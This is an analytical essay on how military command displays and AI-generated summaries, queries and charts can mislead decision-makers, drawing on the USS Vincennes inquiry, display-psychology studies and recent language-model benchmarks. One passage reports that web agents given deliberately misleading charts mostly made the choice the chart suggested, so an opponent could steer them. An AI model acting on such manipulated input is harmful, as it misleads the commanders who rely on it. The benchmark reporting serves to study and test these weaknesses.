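Software can also adjust the colour scale to fit each week's data. The district with the most attacks is then always dark red, whether it had 20 attacks or four, and the map may look unchanged even after attacks have fallen steadily for a month.

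To keep a zoomed-out map readable, software often replaces several symbols with one. If 20 vehicles are in a village and ten are in a wood 6 km to the east, an icon at their average position will be 2 km east of the village. This does little harm to someone who wants to know roughly how many vehicles are in the area, but a grid reference taken from the icon will be for a place with no vehicles.

Suppose four targets on a ranked list score 0.81, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.52, and the typical error (the standard deviation) of each score is 0.05. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference between two scores is

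√(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07

The gap between first and second place is 0.01. If the errors also follow a bell curve and nothing else favours either target, there is about a 56% chance that the first really outranks the second, which is little better than a coin toss. The gap between third and fourth is 0.27, so that order is almost certainly right. The list shows both gaps as a step of one line. A display that shows only the top two also removes the third target because of an almost meaningless difference.

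### Why people prefer displays that serve them worse

Displays that look more like the battlefield, with hills in three dimensions and aircraft that resemble aircraft, can also mislead. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, describe a series of studies for the US Navy in which people strongly preferred realistic displays and expected to do better with them, but did worse. They define naive realism as "misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays".

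In their explanation, the brain samples only a little of what is in view and fills in the rest using assumptions. Because looking at a scene still feels easy, accurate and complete, people expect a realistic picture to be just as easy to read. Within arm's reach, the errors from these assumptions are small, and people get constant feedback from touching and moving things. A 3D map shows much larger distances and gives no such feedback.

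One of these assumptions distorts distance. In a perspective view, lengths that run away from the viewer shrink faster with distance than lengths that run across the view, but people tend to treat both as shrinking at the slower rate. If two one-kilometre stretches of road run away from the viewer and the second is twice as far off as the first, the second appears about a quarter as long on the screen. A viewer who expects it to appear half as long, as a width would, will judge it to be about 500 metres. Smallman and St. John report that this error appeared in 71% of line drawings by a large sample of psychology students. They also found 3D perspective views poor for precise judgments of distance and relative position, which commanders often need from a map.

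Realistic icons also did badly in tests that involved naming, memorising and searching for ships and aircraft. People identified flat military symbols better than miniature 3D models, although they preferred the models. Many aircraft look alike, whereas military symbols are meant to be easy to tell apart. A 3D model also has to show heading, pitch and distance in one small picture. In an example from the article, two model aircraft seem to be flying in the same direction, but one is flying level to the south-east and the other is descending to the east.

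A live display is similarly appealing because the user seems to be watching events as they happen. Smallman and St. John found that people could do little better than chance at detecting changes on a busy display, even while actively monitoring it, and that they overestimated their own ability. An instant replay, which many participants expected to help, left them worse off than having no tool because they missed new changes while watching old ones. A plain table of important changes, called CHEX, improved response times by up to 80% and reduced misses to zero.

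The evidence is limited because Smallman and St. John are summarising their own experiments, including tests of a tool they developed, and they give no participant numbers for the comparisons of 2D and 3D displays. However, a follow-up article with nearly the same title, *Naïve Realism* (2011), reports that, across numerous evaluations, more realism often impaired performance. Smallman and St. John also cite research by the psychologist Mary Hegarty and others showing that animations do little more than still pictures to help people understand a sequence of events.

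Users may reasonably want realism because they worry that a designer will remove something they need. Kahl and colleagues argue that a 3D operational picture makes it easier to plan routes, check lines of sight and see what the terrain hides. But some of these tasks need a 3D model only inside the computer. For example, software can calculate which stretches of road are visible from a hill and mark them on a flat map. Kahl and colleagues also warn that the newest photorealistic methods often lack geometric reliability, so measurements taken from a very convincing scene may be inaccurate.

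### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and believed it was descending towards them, when it was climbing. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry compared the crew's testimony with the radar data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system (U.S. Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988).

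The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". About three minutes later, the identification supervisor reported a transponder reply in a military mode, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis recorded no such reply from the airliner. Its transponder sent a different code throughout the flight, in a mode that both civilian and military aircraft used.

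The military reply may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the supervisor's separate device had been set to pick up signals around the airport and its range setting did not follow the airliner automatically. Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen, so the senior officers could see a definite label that was based on a doubtful report.

The control room had four large screens, each 42 inches square. They showed flat symbols with lines for course and speed, but could not show altitude in real time. To find the altitude, someone had to select the track and read a number on a console, then compare it with an earlier number to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. A large screen also showed the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. The airliner was inside the corridor, about three miles from the centreline, but the captain, Will Rogers, found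 that distance suspicious.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis | What the crew broadcast or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 7,000 feet | Radio warnings to the aircraft gave 7,000 feet |
| 20 | About 10,000 feet | A radio warning gave 10,000 feet, but two operators later recalled a descent |
| 15 | About 11,000 feet | The tactical information coordinator recalled 11,000 feet; another operator recalled 7,700 |
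| 12 | 12,370 feet | One operator recalled hearing that it had dropped by 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10, as the first missile left | 12,950 feet | The coordinator recalled 10,000 feet and falling; another operator recalled 7,800 |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 feet | Two operators recalled 7,000 feet |

The tactical information coordinator called out the supposed descent over the ship's internal circuit. Captain Rogers's main air-defence adviser passed it on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. The adviser later said he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, with his own display set to follow them, and relied on these spoken reports. According to the inquiry, he decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

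The error then reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its usual air corridor.

One explanation of the shootdown is that the display made the climb hard to see. Crowe gave this some support in his review of the inquiry by recommending that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, and putting the vital data there so that officers would not have to look back and forth between displays.

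Others put more blame on the crew. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the adviser's console would have shown the altitude increasing. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress who expect an attack may misperceive information that doesn't fit. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described leaked findings along these lines before the inquiry was published.

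*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) uses the case as an example of algorithm aversion. It says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. The inquiry contradicts this. Crowe wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify aircraft types, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that this aircraft was not an F-14. Aegis did have the correct altitude and transponder code, but the adviser never checked the altitude on his console, so he could not have rejected it.

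The record supports both human error and poor display design as causes. The crew's radio warnings gave altitudes that matched the tapes, so the consoles were readable. The lack of a trend indicator can explain why people failed to notice the climb, but not why several remembered a descent. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet twice, once between 29 and 25 miles from the ship and again as it fell after the missiles hit. Some operators may have remembered a real altitude reading but been wrong about when they saw it, although the inquiry could not establish this. An altitude trend on the large screen would have given everyone a chance to challenge the coordinator's reports.

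A reused track number may have added to the confusion. The ship first reported the airliner as track 4474, and the airliner's number later changed to 4131. When an operator selected 4474 for five seconds, that number belonged to another aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The ship's report that day gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although Aegis had recorded about 380. The report may have used the other aircraft's speed, but the similarity could be a coincidence.

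The tapes cannot show which tracks Rogers and his two senior officers had selected on their own consoles. It is also uncertain whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered the warnings.

### When software chooses the view

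After visiting a mock-up of the Aegis control room, Crowe wrote that the commanding officer needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. That need is the main argument for letting software tailor the display to each user or question. An artillery officer and a supply officer need different parts of the same database, and neither wants to search through every symbol. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, argue that military decisions have become too complex and fast-changing for individuals to understand quickly on their own, and they want command systems that use AI to adapt.

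*AI4VIS* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reviews 98 papers from ten fields on using AI to create, improve and analyse charts. Some automatic chart design systems follow rules written by experts, while others learn from existing charts. In a headquarters, such software could produce a narrative layout, which arranges events in order with a short text and a small map for each. An officer starting a shift could read this much faster than a screen with several hundred symbols.

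CHEX, a table of changes that stayed available beside the map, helped people more than watching or replaying events did. This gives some support for letting software select information. But a view that changes with each question may not work as well, because the user has to relearn the layout and may not know what the software has left out.

Choosing what is relevant also requires an assumption about what is happening. If the Vincennes had had tailored displays, software that treated altitude as vital for any approaching aircraft might have put the climb on the large screen. But if the software had accepted the "F-14" tag and chosen a view for an incoming fighter, it might have shown missile ranges and hidden the airline timetable and the air corridor. Every remaining item would have been correct, but the display would have removed evidence against the tag. A narrative layout can also mislead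 by leaving out events that don't fit its story, or by placing two unrelated events next to each other so that one seems to have caused the other.

Tailoring also makes it harder for officers to notice that their displays differ. If one asks about "threats near the bridge" and another about "activity near the bridge", the software may choose different areas, time periods and colour scales. Madison and colleagues describe confirmation briefings, in which subordinates restate the mission and their plans so that the commander can catch misunderstandings. Such a briefing might reveal that two officers are working from different displays, but only if they mention a detail that differs.

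Copying a chart into a slide can make it even harder to check. Wu and colleagues note that people commonly save charts as ordinary images, which do not preserve the underlying data or the rules used to draw them. Some researchers have hidden this information inside the image so that software can recover it. Without that information, a commander who receives the slide cannot restore the items the software left out or see where it set the cut-offs, even if the original system could show both with a click.

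## How reliable are summaries and charts written by language models?

Software that tailors a display chooses among existing records, but a language model also produces sentences, totals and charts that nobody reported. The model makes several choices in turning a user's plain-English question into an answer, and the answer may not show them.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a commander asks, "How many of our tanks in the north can move?" The model turns the question into a query, often in SQL, a language for requesting records from a database. The database runs the query and returns rows or a total. The model then writes a sentence from the result, or writes code that other software runs to draw a chart.

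In this invented case there are 40 tanks, and the database adds a row each time a crew reports its tank's condition. Every crew has reported twice today. In the morning 34 tanks were ready, and by the afternoon six of those had broken down. All three of these queries look reasonable:

| What the query counts | Answer |
|---|---|
| Rows marked "ready" today | 62 |
| Tanks that reported "ready" at any time today | 34 |
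| Tanks whose latest report is "ready" | 28 |

Suppose a commander who has 40 tanks asks a language model how many tanks in the north can move, and the right answer is 28. The commander would notice that an answer of 62 is wrong, but 34 is believable. The filters used to count the tanks can also be wrong. "The north" might be a named sector or everything above a line on the map, and "can move" might include a tank with no fuel.

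*GROUND* (2026) notes that the standard tests of generated queries do not make rules like these a main part of the score. The tests also neglect limits on which rows a user may see. Such limits could matter in NATO's version of Maven, where countries restrict the use of their intelligence. If an officer cannot see one country's records, even a correct query may return a total that is too low.

To answer a question about written reports, the software has to search them. It typically cuts the reports into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives the language model the passages closest in meaning to the question. If it retrieves 10 passages and 14 are relevant, at least four relevant passages never reach the model. A search for "enemy withdrawal" may also miss a report of soldiers digging trenches, which is evidence against a withdrawal but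 uses different words. If the model then writes that there are no reports of enemy soldiers staying, the search may simply have missed one.

Even when given the right passages, a language model can include a detail that none of them contains, drop a qualifier or add up the figures wrongly.

### How often queries go wrong

Researchers usually test a generated query by running it and comparing its result with that of a reference query, a method that *EntSQL* (2026) calls execution accuracy. By this measure, a query that runs but returns the wrong number of tanks has failed.

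In a pilot for *ESQ-Bench* (2026), 45 of 46 queries written by GPT-4o-mini ran, but only 28 returned the right result. The other 17 that ran gave a wrong answer without an error message. On the full set of 550 questions, the larger GPT-4o scored 79.8%, 60.3% and 57.2% on three groups of questions. The score on an earlier version of the third group, with only 48 questions, was 95.8%, so buyers have reason to be wary of a vendor's short demonstration. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

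The wording of a request also affects accuracy. *Agentic Jackal* (2026) reports that models given one attempt at searching a task-tracking database correctly translated over 90% of literal requests into queries, but fewer than 30% of paraphrased ones. A commander who asks which units are "in trouble" is unlikely to use the database's terms. Some systems let the model check the result and try again. This helps when a query fails or returns nothing, but a wrong total that looks believable, such as 34 tanks, contains no obvious error to prompt a retry.

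### What a summary loses

Suppose a commander asks at 14:00 whether the enemy is leaving a village. The search finds all five relevant reports, and the model writes, "Drone, patrol, allied and signals reporting shows that enemy forces are withdrawing north from the village."

| Time and source | Report | What the sentence loses |
|---|---|---|
| 06:10, drone | Twelve vehicles drove north; cloud hid the eastern half of the village | The number, the time and the unseen half |
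| 07:30, patrol | Engine noise to the north, "probably" tracked vehicles leaving | The doubt, and the fact that the patrol saw nothing |
| 09:00, allied headquarters | The enemy "appears" to be withdrawing, judging by the 06:10 drone video | The hedge, and the fact that this is the drone's evidence again |
| 11:45, observation post | About 30 soldiers digging trenches at the eastern edge | The entire report |
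| 13:20, intercepted radio message | One company will move north after dark if fuel arrives | The size of the force, the condition and the fact that the move has not happened |

The four sources that the sentence names are real, and each reported something about movement north. But the latest direct sighting was of soldiers preparing to stay, in the part of the village that the drone could not see. A commander who read only the summary might send in troops who expect the village to be empty.

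A slightly longer summary could avoid this: "Twelve vehicles left at 06:10, but at 11:45 an observer saw about 30 soldiers digging in on the eastern edge. One company may leave tonight." It still omits the patrol and the ally, but neither would change the decision much.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured similar losses in civilian texts by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. It checked whether the summaries turned a claim about a specific group into a general one, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The invented summary makes the first two changes by turning "twelve vehicles drove north" into "enemy forces are withdrawing".

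One of the real summaries, written by Meta's model LLaMA 3.3, described a diabetes drug as effective and safe for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original paper reported only that two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks.

When simply asked to summarise 100 medical abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 added a broad claim to its summaries of 71 of the 80 abstracts that had none. ChatGPT-4o did so for 48, DeepSeek for 29, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 22 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 14. Across all 100 abstracts, the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they made broad claims.

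Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies generally made their summaries worse. DeepSeek's count rose from 29 to 67 and ChatGPT-4o's from 48 to 61, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14 to 8. A setting that makes output less random did help. Adding "be accurate" to a headquarters' instructions may therefore not make its summaries more accurate.

These counts include some harmless changes. Changing "surgery was associated with fewer cancers" to "is associated" makes little difference, because the effect of surgery probably hasn't changed since the study. In a battlefield summary, the same change of tense can turn a report of where the enemy was this morning into a claim about where the enemy is now. Military summaries may overgeneralise more or less often than medical ones, but some of the changes would probably matter more.

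The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and they generally overgeneralised more than the older ones. Later models may be less prone to inventing facts. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer research papers without inventing or distorting anything. With 75 independent answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 4%. But omissions were common, and the larger models left out more than the smaller ones. The models also tended to omit the same information, so comparing summaries from two models may not reveal what is missing.

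Hedges are especially easy to lose in spoken reports. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that condensing transcripts of Japanese videos tended to remove conversational expressions of doubt. Formal expressions of doubt increased in some cases, but by less than the conversational ones fell. If the same happens with radio reports, a summary might drop "I think" from the account of a soldier who was there but keep "assessed as likely" from an intelligence document.

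A change in scientific writing is less direct evidence of the same pattern. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. This compares two periods, so it cannot show that the models caused the decline.

Models can also make a text too vague. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), models that wrote policy briefs from scientific papers sometimes reduced detailed findings to a general description of the topic. A military summary might similarly say "the enemy remains active in the area", which is true in the village case but of no use to the commander.

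### Charts that run but are wrong

When chart code fails to run, the user sees an error or a blank space, but a chart that runs with the wrong data looks like any other chart. *IChart2Code* (2026) tested 1,508 interactive charts from four models, and 288 of them did not run. Of the 1,220 that did, about 315 (25.8%) had at least one data error, slightly more than the number that failed to run.

*Where LLMs Fail with Visualization DSLs* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5 was asked for a chart coloured by risk level. GPT-5 included each item's risk level in the code, but not in the place the charting software reads colours from. A commander might think the colours on such a chart show risk levels when they mean something else or nothing.

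Better models do not necessarily remove this problem. According to *RealChart2Code* (2026), models whose weights are public often wrote code that crashed, whereas Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1 rarely did. Most of the failures from those two models were charts that looked right but had data on the wrong axis or used the wrong visual feature. These errors are harder to notice than a crash, so a staff officer may catch a smaller share of a better model's mistakes. In one task in *DV-World* (2026), GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of data errors among the models, at 29%.

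Asking a model to correct a chart can also introduce new errors. *RealChart2Code* found that models often made the requested change but broke something that had been right. An officer who asks for larger labels should therefore check the numbers again.

### When a model reads a chart

Language models also read charts, such as those in uploaded briefing slides. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on charts with faults such as a cut-off axis or an upside-down scale. The models answered 26.4% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing. On two sets of these charts, the models scored 24% and 22%, where people had scored 39% and 49%.

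Newer models are much better at reading ordinary charts. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did better overall than the general public had on a similar test. But a model that scores well overall can still fail badly at one task. When asked to compare areas on a shaded map, GPT-5.2 was right 1% of the time with the basic instructions. The public had scored 92%, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 was perfect at reading a single area's value from the same kind of map, where people scored only 24%. A headquarters that tested it only on single values would have missed the problem.

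The three models were also poor at identifying what made a chart misleading. On 285 charts that Seto and colleagues had corrected, Gemini reported 625 faults that weren't there, GPT-5.2 reported 418 and Claude reported 250. With that many false alarms, staff might soon stop reading a model's warnings.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, tested how misleading charts affect models that act on what they read. They built 140 office tasks, such as choosing which region should get priority, and gave each task to 13 models twice. The web page was the same both times except for the chart, which was clear in one version and misleading in the other. On average, the models succeeded 77.4% of the time with the clear chart and 43.2% with the misleading one.

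| Model | Success with clear charts | Success with misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% |

The latest version in each family did best on misleading charts, but the middle version did worse than the one before it, so a headquarters can't assume that an update will improve performance. In 616 of the 689 cases where a model failed only with the misleading chart, it made the wrong choice that the chart suggested. An opponent who could alter a chart might therefore be able to steer the model towards a particular action.

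A general warning about misleading charts raised six models' average success rate on such charts only from 40.8% to 45.6%. Li and colleagues deliberately chose misleading charts, so the results do not show how often a model would misread a typical military dashboard. They do suggest what could happen with a bad one, such as an attack map with a poorly chosen cut-off.

Giving the model the numbers instead of the picture may work better. Tonglet and colleagues had three of the smaller models copy the data from each chart into a table, and another model then answered from the table alone. Accuracy on misleading charts rose by 15 to 20 percentage points. On charts that weren't misleading, it fell by up to 8.5 points for two of the models because they made copying mistakes. A system could skip the copying only if it had access to the original database rather than just a slide.

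### What is known about military use

On 7 July 2026, the US Marine Corps moved its situation reports to ODIN, the Operational Data Integration Nexus, an application inside Maven. Units at each level of command used to write these reports as text and combine them by hand for the level above. According to the U.S. Marine Corps (2026), units now enter structured data, and AI aggregates details such as personnel, equipment and supplies into a dashboard. The Corps calls ODIN its future "single source of truth" for operational data.

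The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) does not mention a language model, and software can add up numbers from forms without one. The announcement says the application will produce custom reports but doesn't explain how. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the error rates of language-model summaries to ODIN's dashboard.

Structured entries avoid some of the problems with summaries, because software can total a column of numbers more reliably than it can interpret a page of text. But a qualifier can also disappear when someone fills in the form. An officer who would once have written "12 vehicles working, though three may not survive a long drive" may now enter only "12". The warning reaches the commander only if the form has room for it and the dashboard shows it. The Marine Corps' announcements cover neither point.

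Marines can also use language models outside Maven. Semper Admin Portal's *Enterprise AI, Data, and Software Platforms* lists GenAI.mil for generative AI work with sensitive but unclassified information. GenAI.mil offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). A summary in a commander's inbox could therefore come from a different model than Maven's summary of the same events.

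Neither of the Marine Corps' announcements reports an accuracy test, and the accounts of Maven by CSIS, CBS News and Defense One give no error rate for its summaries. The studies of summaries, queries and charts used civilian material, so applying their results to a military headquarters is an inference. They are better evidence of the kinds of error to look for than of how often those errors occur in Maven.

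Probasco and colleagues argue that a military should limit language models to a defined set of tasks and test them on those tasks. They worry about products that vendors advertise as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because operators are likely to use them for untested tasks.

### The comparison with staff officers

People also write bad summaries. On the Vincennes, officers repeated a false report that an aircraft was descending while a console showed it climbing. Under the Marine Corps' old process, a report might pass through several rounds of human editing. If each of four levels of command had an 80% chance of keeping a particular warning, the warning would reach the top only 41% of the time. A model that worked directly from the original reports and kept the warning 60% of the time would do better, even though it was less reliable than any single level.

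Peters and Chin-Yee provide some evidence against this reply. They compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s review service. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad claims. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in a model's summary as in an expert's.

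But the comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and left out the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts. The experts were also writing for other doctors, and a tired officer with ten minutes to prepare a briefing may do much worse than they did. A headquarters could test this fairly by giving its own staff and its current model the same reports and the same deadline.

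A second reply is that a summary can link each claim to its source. In the village case, a reader who opened the allied report would find that it relied on the drone video, and one who opened the intercepted message would learn that one company was waiting for fuel. But links wouldn't lead the reader to the report of soldiers digging trenches, because the summary doesn't mention it. To check a total such as 34 tanks, the reader would need to see the query as well as the rows it returned.

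Links also help only if people open them. Peters and Chin-Yee scored texts, and the studies of queries and charts scored the models' output, so none of them measured how often readers open links. Time is one obstacle. If a headquarters receives 50 summaries a day with four links each, and each link takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes nearly seven hours. A printed one-page brief has no links to open.

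A second model could do the checking, but it might approve false claims. In *Sci2Pol*, leading models asked to verify claims tended to accept wrong ones that were plausible. The sentence about the village would be hard for such a model to judge, because four of the five reports appear to support it.

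## Does showing uncertainty lead to better decisions?

Much of the information lost between a sensor and the screen is about uncertainty, such as the second most likely label for an object, the possible error in its position, or the word "probably" in a patrol's report. The obvious remedy is to show this uncertainty on the display. The theoretical case for doing so is strong, but the experimental support is patchy.

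### When 60% and 95% call for different decisions

Suppose a commander must decide whether to fire at a vehicle that may be hostile. Firing at a harmless vehicle is a false alarm, and letting a hostile one go is a miss. If *p* is the probability that the vehicle is hostile, firing costs (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm on average, and holding fire costs *p* × the cost of a miss. Firing is the better choice when

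*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If firing on a vehicle that isn't hostile does 9 units of harm and holding fire on a hostile one does 1, the commander should fire only when the chance that the vehicle is hostile is above 90%. For a vehicle with a 60% chance of being hostile, firing does 3.6 units of harm on average and holding fire does 0.6, so the commander should hold fire. For a vehicle with a 95% chance, firing does 0.45 and holding fire does 0.95, so the commander should fire. A display that draws the same red diamond for both vehicles hides this difference.

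The threshold for firing depends on the situation. For a ship that may be under attack, failing to fire at a real attacker could be nine times as bad as firing at a harmless contact, which lowers the threshold to 10%. The captain should then fire whether the probability of an attack is 60% or 95%, so knowing the exact figure doesn't change the decision. An experiment can therefore find that a display made no difference to decisions even if everyone read it correctly.

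Commanders can often wait and look again. Suppose a second look costs 0.5, in fuel and lost time, and settles the question. With the original costs, looking again is the best choice when the probability is between 50% and about 94%, holding fire is best below that range, and shooting is best above it. A plain red diamond also gives no sign that the vehicle needs a second look.

Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, found that uncertain cues shifted people's threshold for judging someone friend or foe. A display may therefore change both how much evidence people have and how much they need before deciding.

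### Ways to draw doubt

*Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian defence department, lists 11 types of uncertainty, including the age of a report, the reliability of its source and disagreement between reports. It divides methods of drawing uncertainty into those that change the symbol itself and those that add something next to it.

| Format | How it might show a possible launcher | What it can leave unclear |
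|---|---|---|
| Position ellipse | An oval around the likely position | How likely the launcher is to be inside |
| Faded or blended symbol | A blurred diamond, or one mixed with the friendly shape | Whether the doubt is about identity, position or age |
| Number | "Hostile, 60%" | Whether 60% of such vehicles really are hostile |
| Words | "Probably hostile" | What range of probabilities the word covers |
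| Several pictures | Three small maps with the launcher in different places | How likely each map is |

Some software shows possible versions of the battlefield one after another instead of side by side, so a symbol whose position is uncertain jumps around while a well-established one stays nearly still.

### Pictures against numbers

Andre and Cutler (1998) wrote in *Displaying Uncertainty in Advanced Navigation Systems* that few human-factors researchers had addressed the question. Their two initial studies were meant to demonstrate that showing uncertainty was useful and to find the best way to draw it. They concluded that future multi-sensor displays would depend on presenting uncertainty skilfully.

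Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, tested symbols that became more degraded or blended as a radar contact's identity became less certain. They first checked that people could put such symbols in order, using five sets. They then used three of the sets in a task where participants decided whether contacts on a simulated radar screen were hostile or friendly. One group saw degraded symbols with probabilities, another saw ordinary symbols with probabilities, and a third saw only degraded symbols. The third group did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest, so adding probabilities to the degraded symbols brought no benefit.

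Chung and Wark likewise report that adding written confidence levels to a graphic made people worse at identifying targets. They suggest that information overload may be the reason. But their review draws on Finger and Bisantz's work, so it may not be independent confirmation.

The number of levels of uncertainty a display shows may matter more than whether it uses pictures or numbers. Bisantz and colleagues (2005), in *Displaying uncertainty*, found few differences in performance between formats, but people did better when the information was more specific. NATO's dashed outline shows only one level of doubt, so this evidence suggests that replacing it with a faded symbol that also shows one level would achieve little.

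A submarine's passive sonar only listens, so it gives the direction of a noise but not its distance, course or speed, and software calculates possible combinations of the three. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, asked 15 US Navy officers, all instructors at the submarine school, to manoeuvre a simulated submarine and say when they knew enough to fire a torpedo. Each officer worked through one scenario with these possibilities listed in a table and another with them drawn on a map and related plots.

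The torpedo would have hit 80% of the time with the drawings and 62% with the table. Only the eight officers who taught subjects such as navigation did significantly better with the drawings. They hit 75% of the time, close to the 84% for the seven officers who taught tactics. The officers took an average of 582 seconds with the drawings and 695 with the table, but the times varied so much that this difference may be due to chance.

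The difference in hits may also be due to chance. The article reports 27 hits and 10 misses, or 37 results, although 15 officers with two scenarios each should produce 30. Its chi-squared value for the difference between the displays is 6.5, well above the usual significance cut-off of 3.84, but hit rates of 80% and 62% over 30 runs give only about 1.2. The drawings also contained more information, because they graded every possible solution while the table listed only the most likely.

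Kirschenbaum and colleagues argue that drawings have an advantage because the display should match the question. A submarine's location is a spatial question, so a drawn area saves the officer from converting a table into a mental picture. They cite an earlier experiment by Mahan and colleagues in which people estimated when a ship would reach a pier. For the most difficult cases, an animation of the uncertainty helped, while maps and numbers did not. In Chung and Wark's review, however, still graphics generally worked better than animation, though not every task was about timing.

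Land commanders also have to anticipate where the enemy will go. In *Tactical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, St. John, Callan and colleagues (2000) gave 28 Marine officers and senior non-commissioned officers five minutes to study a battle map with 14 enemy units. The map showed the units' possible positions six hours ahead as dotted arrows, outlined areas ("blobs") or text. In a fourth version, participants had to work out these positions themselves. After studying the map, participants drew the enemy units and their future positions from memory.

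Participants remembered the direction of movement better with arrows than with text or no information. Blobs also worked better than text, but their advantage over no information was less certain. None of the formats improved memory for the units' current positions or for exactly where they would end up. Text did no better than leaving people to infer the movements, which suggests that written boxes beside symbols may not help. However, remembering a map doesn't guarantee a good decision, and St. John and colleagues described the study as exploratory.

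These experiments mostly compare one way of showing uncertainty with another, so they provide little evidence on whether showing it is better than hiding it. Finger and Bisantz gave every group some sign of the uncertainty. Kirschenbaum and colleagues did not test a display without it because submarine systems had shown it for at least 25 years, and the officers would have found its absence impossible. St. John and colleagues did include a group without any marks, but that group also had to work out the enemy's movements, while the others only had to remember them.

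Weather forecasting provides more direct evidence. Kirschenbaum and colleagues cite studies by Nadav-Greenberg, Joslyn and others in which showing the uncertainty in forecasts improved decisions, in one case those of professional forecasters as well as novices. But forecasters can compare each forecast with the actual weather, while a commander may never learn whether a distant vehicle was a launcher.

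### When the doubt is about the AI's judgment

In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) put active-duty US soldiers in a virtual street. A figure in uniform walked towards them, and they had to identify it as friend or enemy from its camouflage, which mixed two patterns in varying proportions. Software drew a box around the figure and, in some trials, also showed an estimate of the threat, either as a partly filled bar or as a row of ten dots. Thirty-six soldiers took part, and the analysis used data from 29.

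The bar and dots had little effect on the overall error rate. They did seem to change the soldiers' habit of being careful before calling someone an enemy. The table covers figures that wore one pattern throughout and started 75 metres away:

| Display | Wrong when the soldier said "enemy" | Wrong when the soldier said "friend" |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

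In combat, mistaking a friend for an enemy can lead soldiers to shoot their own side. Gardony and colleagues interpret the change as greater trust in the AI when the figure was hard to see. But the simulated estimate was less accurate when the figure was far away, so the soldiers may have been trusting it when it was least reliable. They answered in 3.3 seconds on average, which left little time for the estimate to improve.

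The analysis did not directly test whether the three percentages for "enemy" differ, and the printed error range for the 39%, 1% to 22%, cannot be right because it does not include 39%. The box alone also did not indicate whether the figure was an enemy. The experiment therefore compares advice marked as uncertain with no advice. Testing the effect of showing uncertainty would require a third group that saw the AI's label without the uncertainty.

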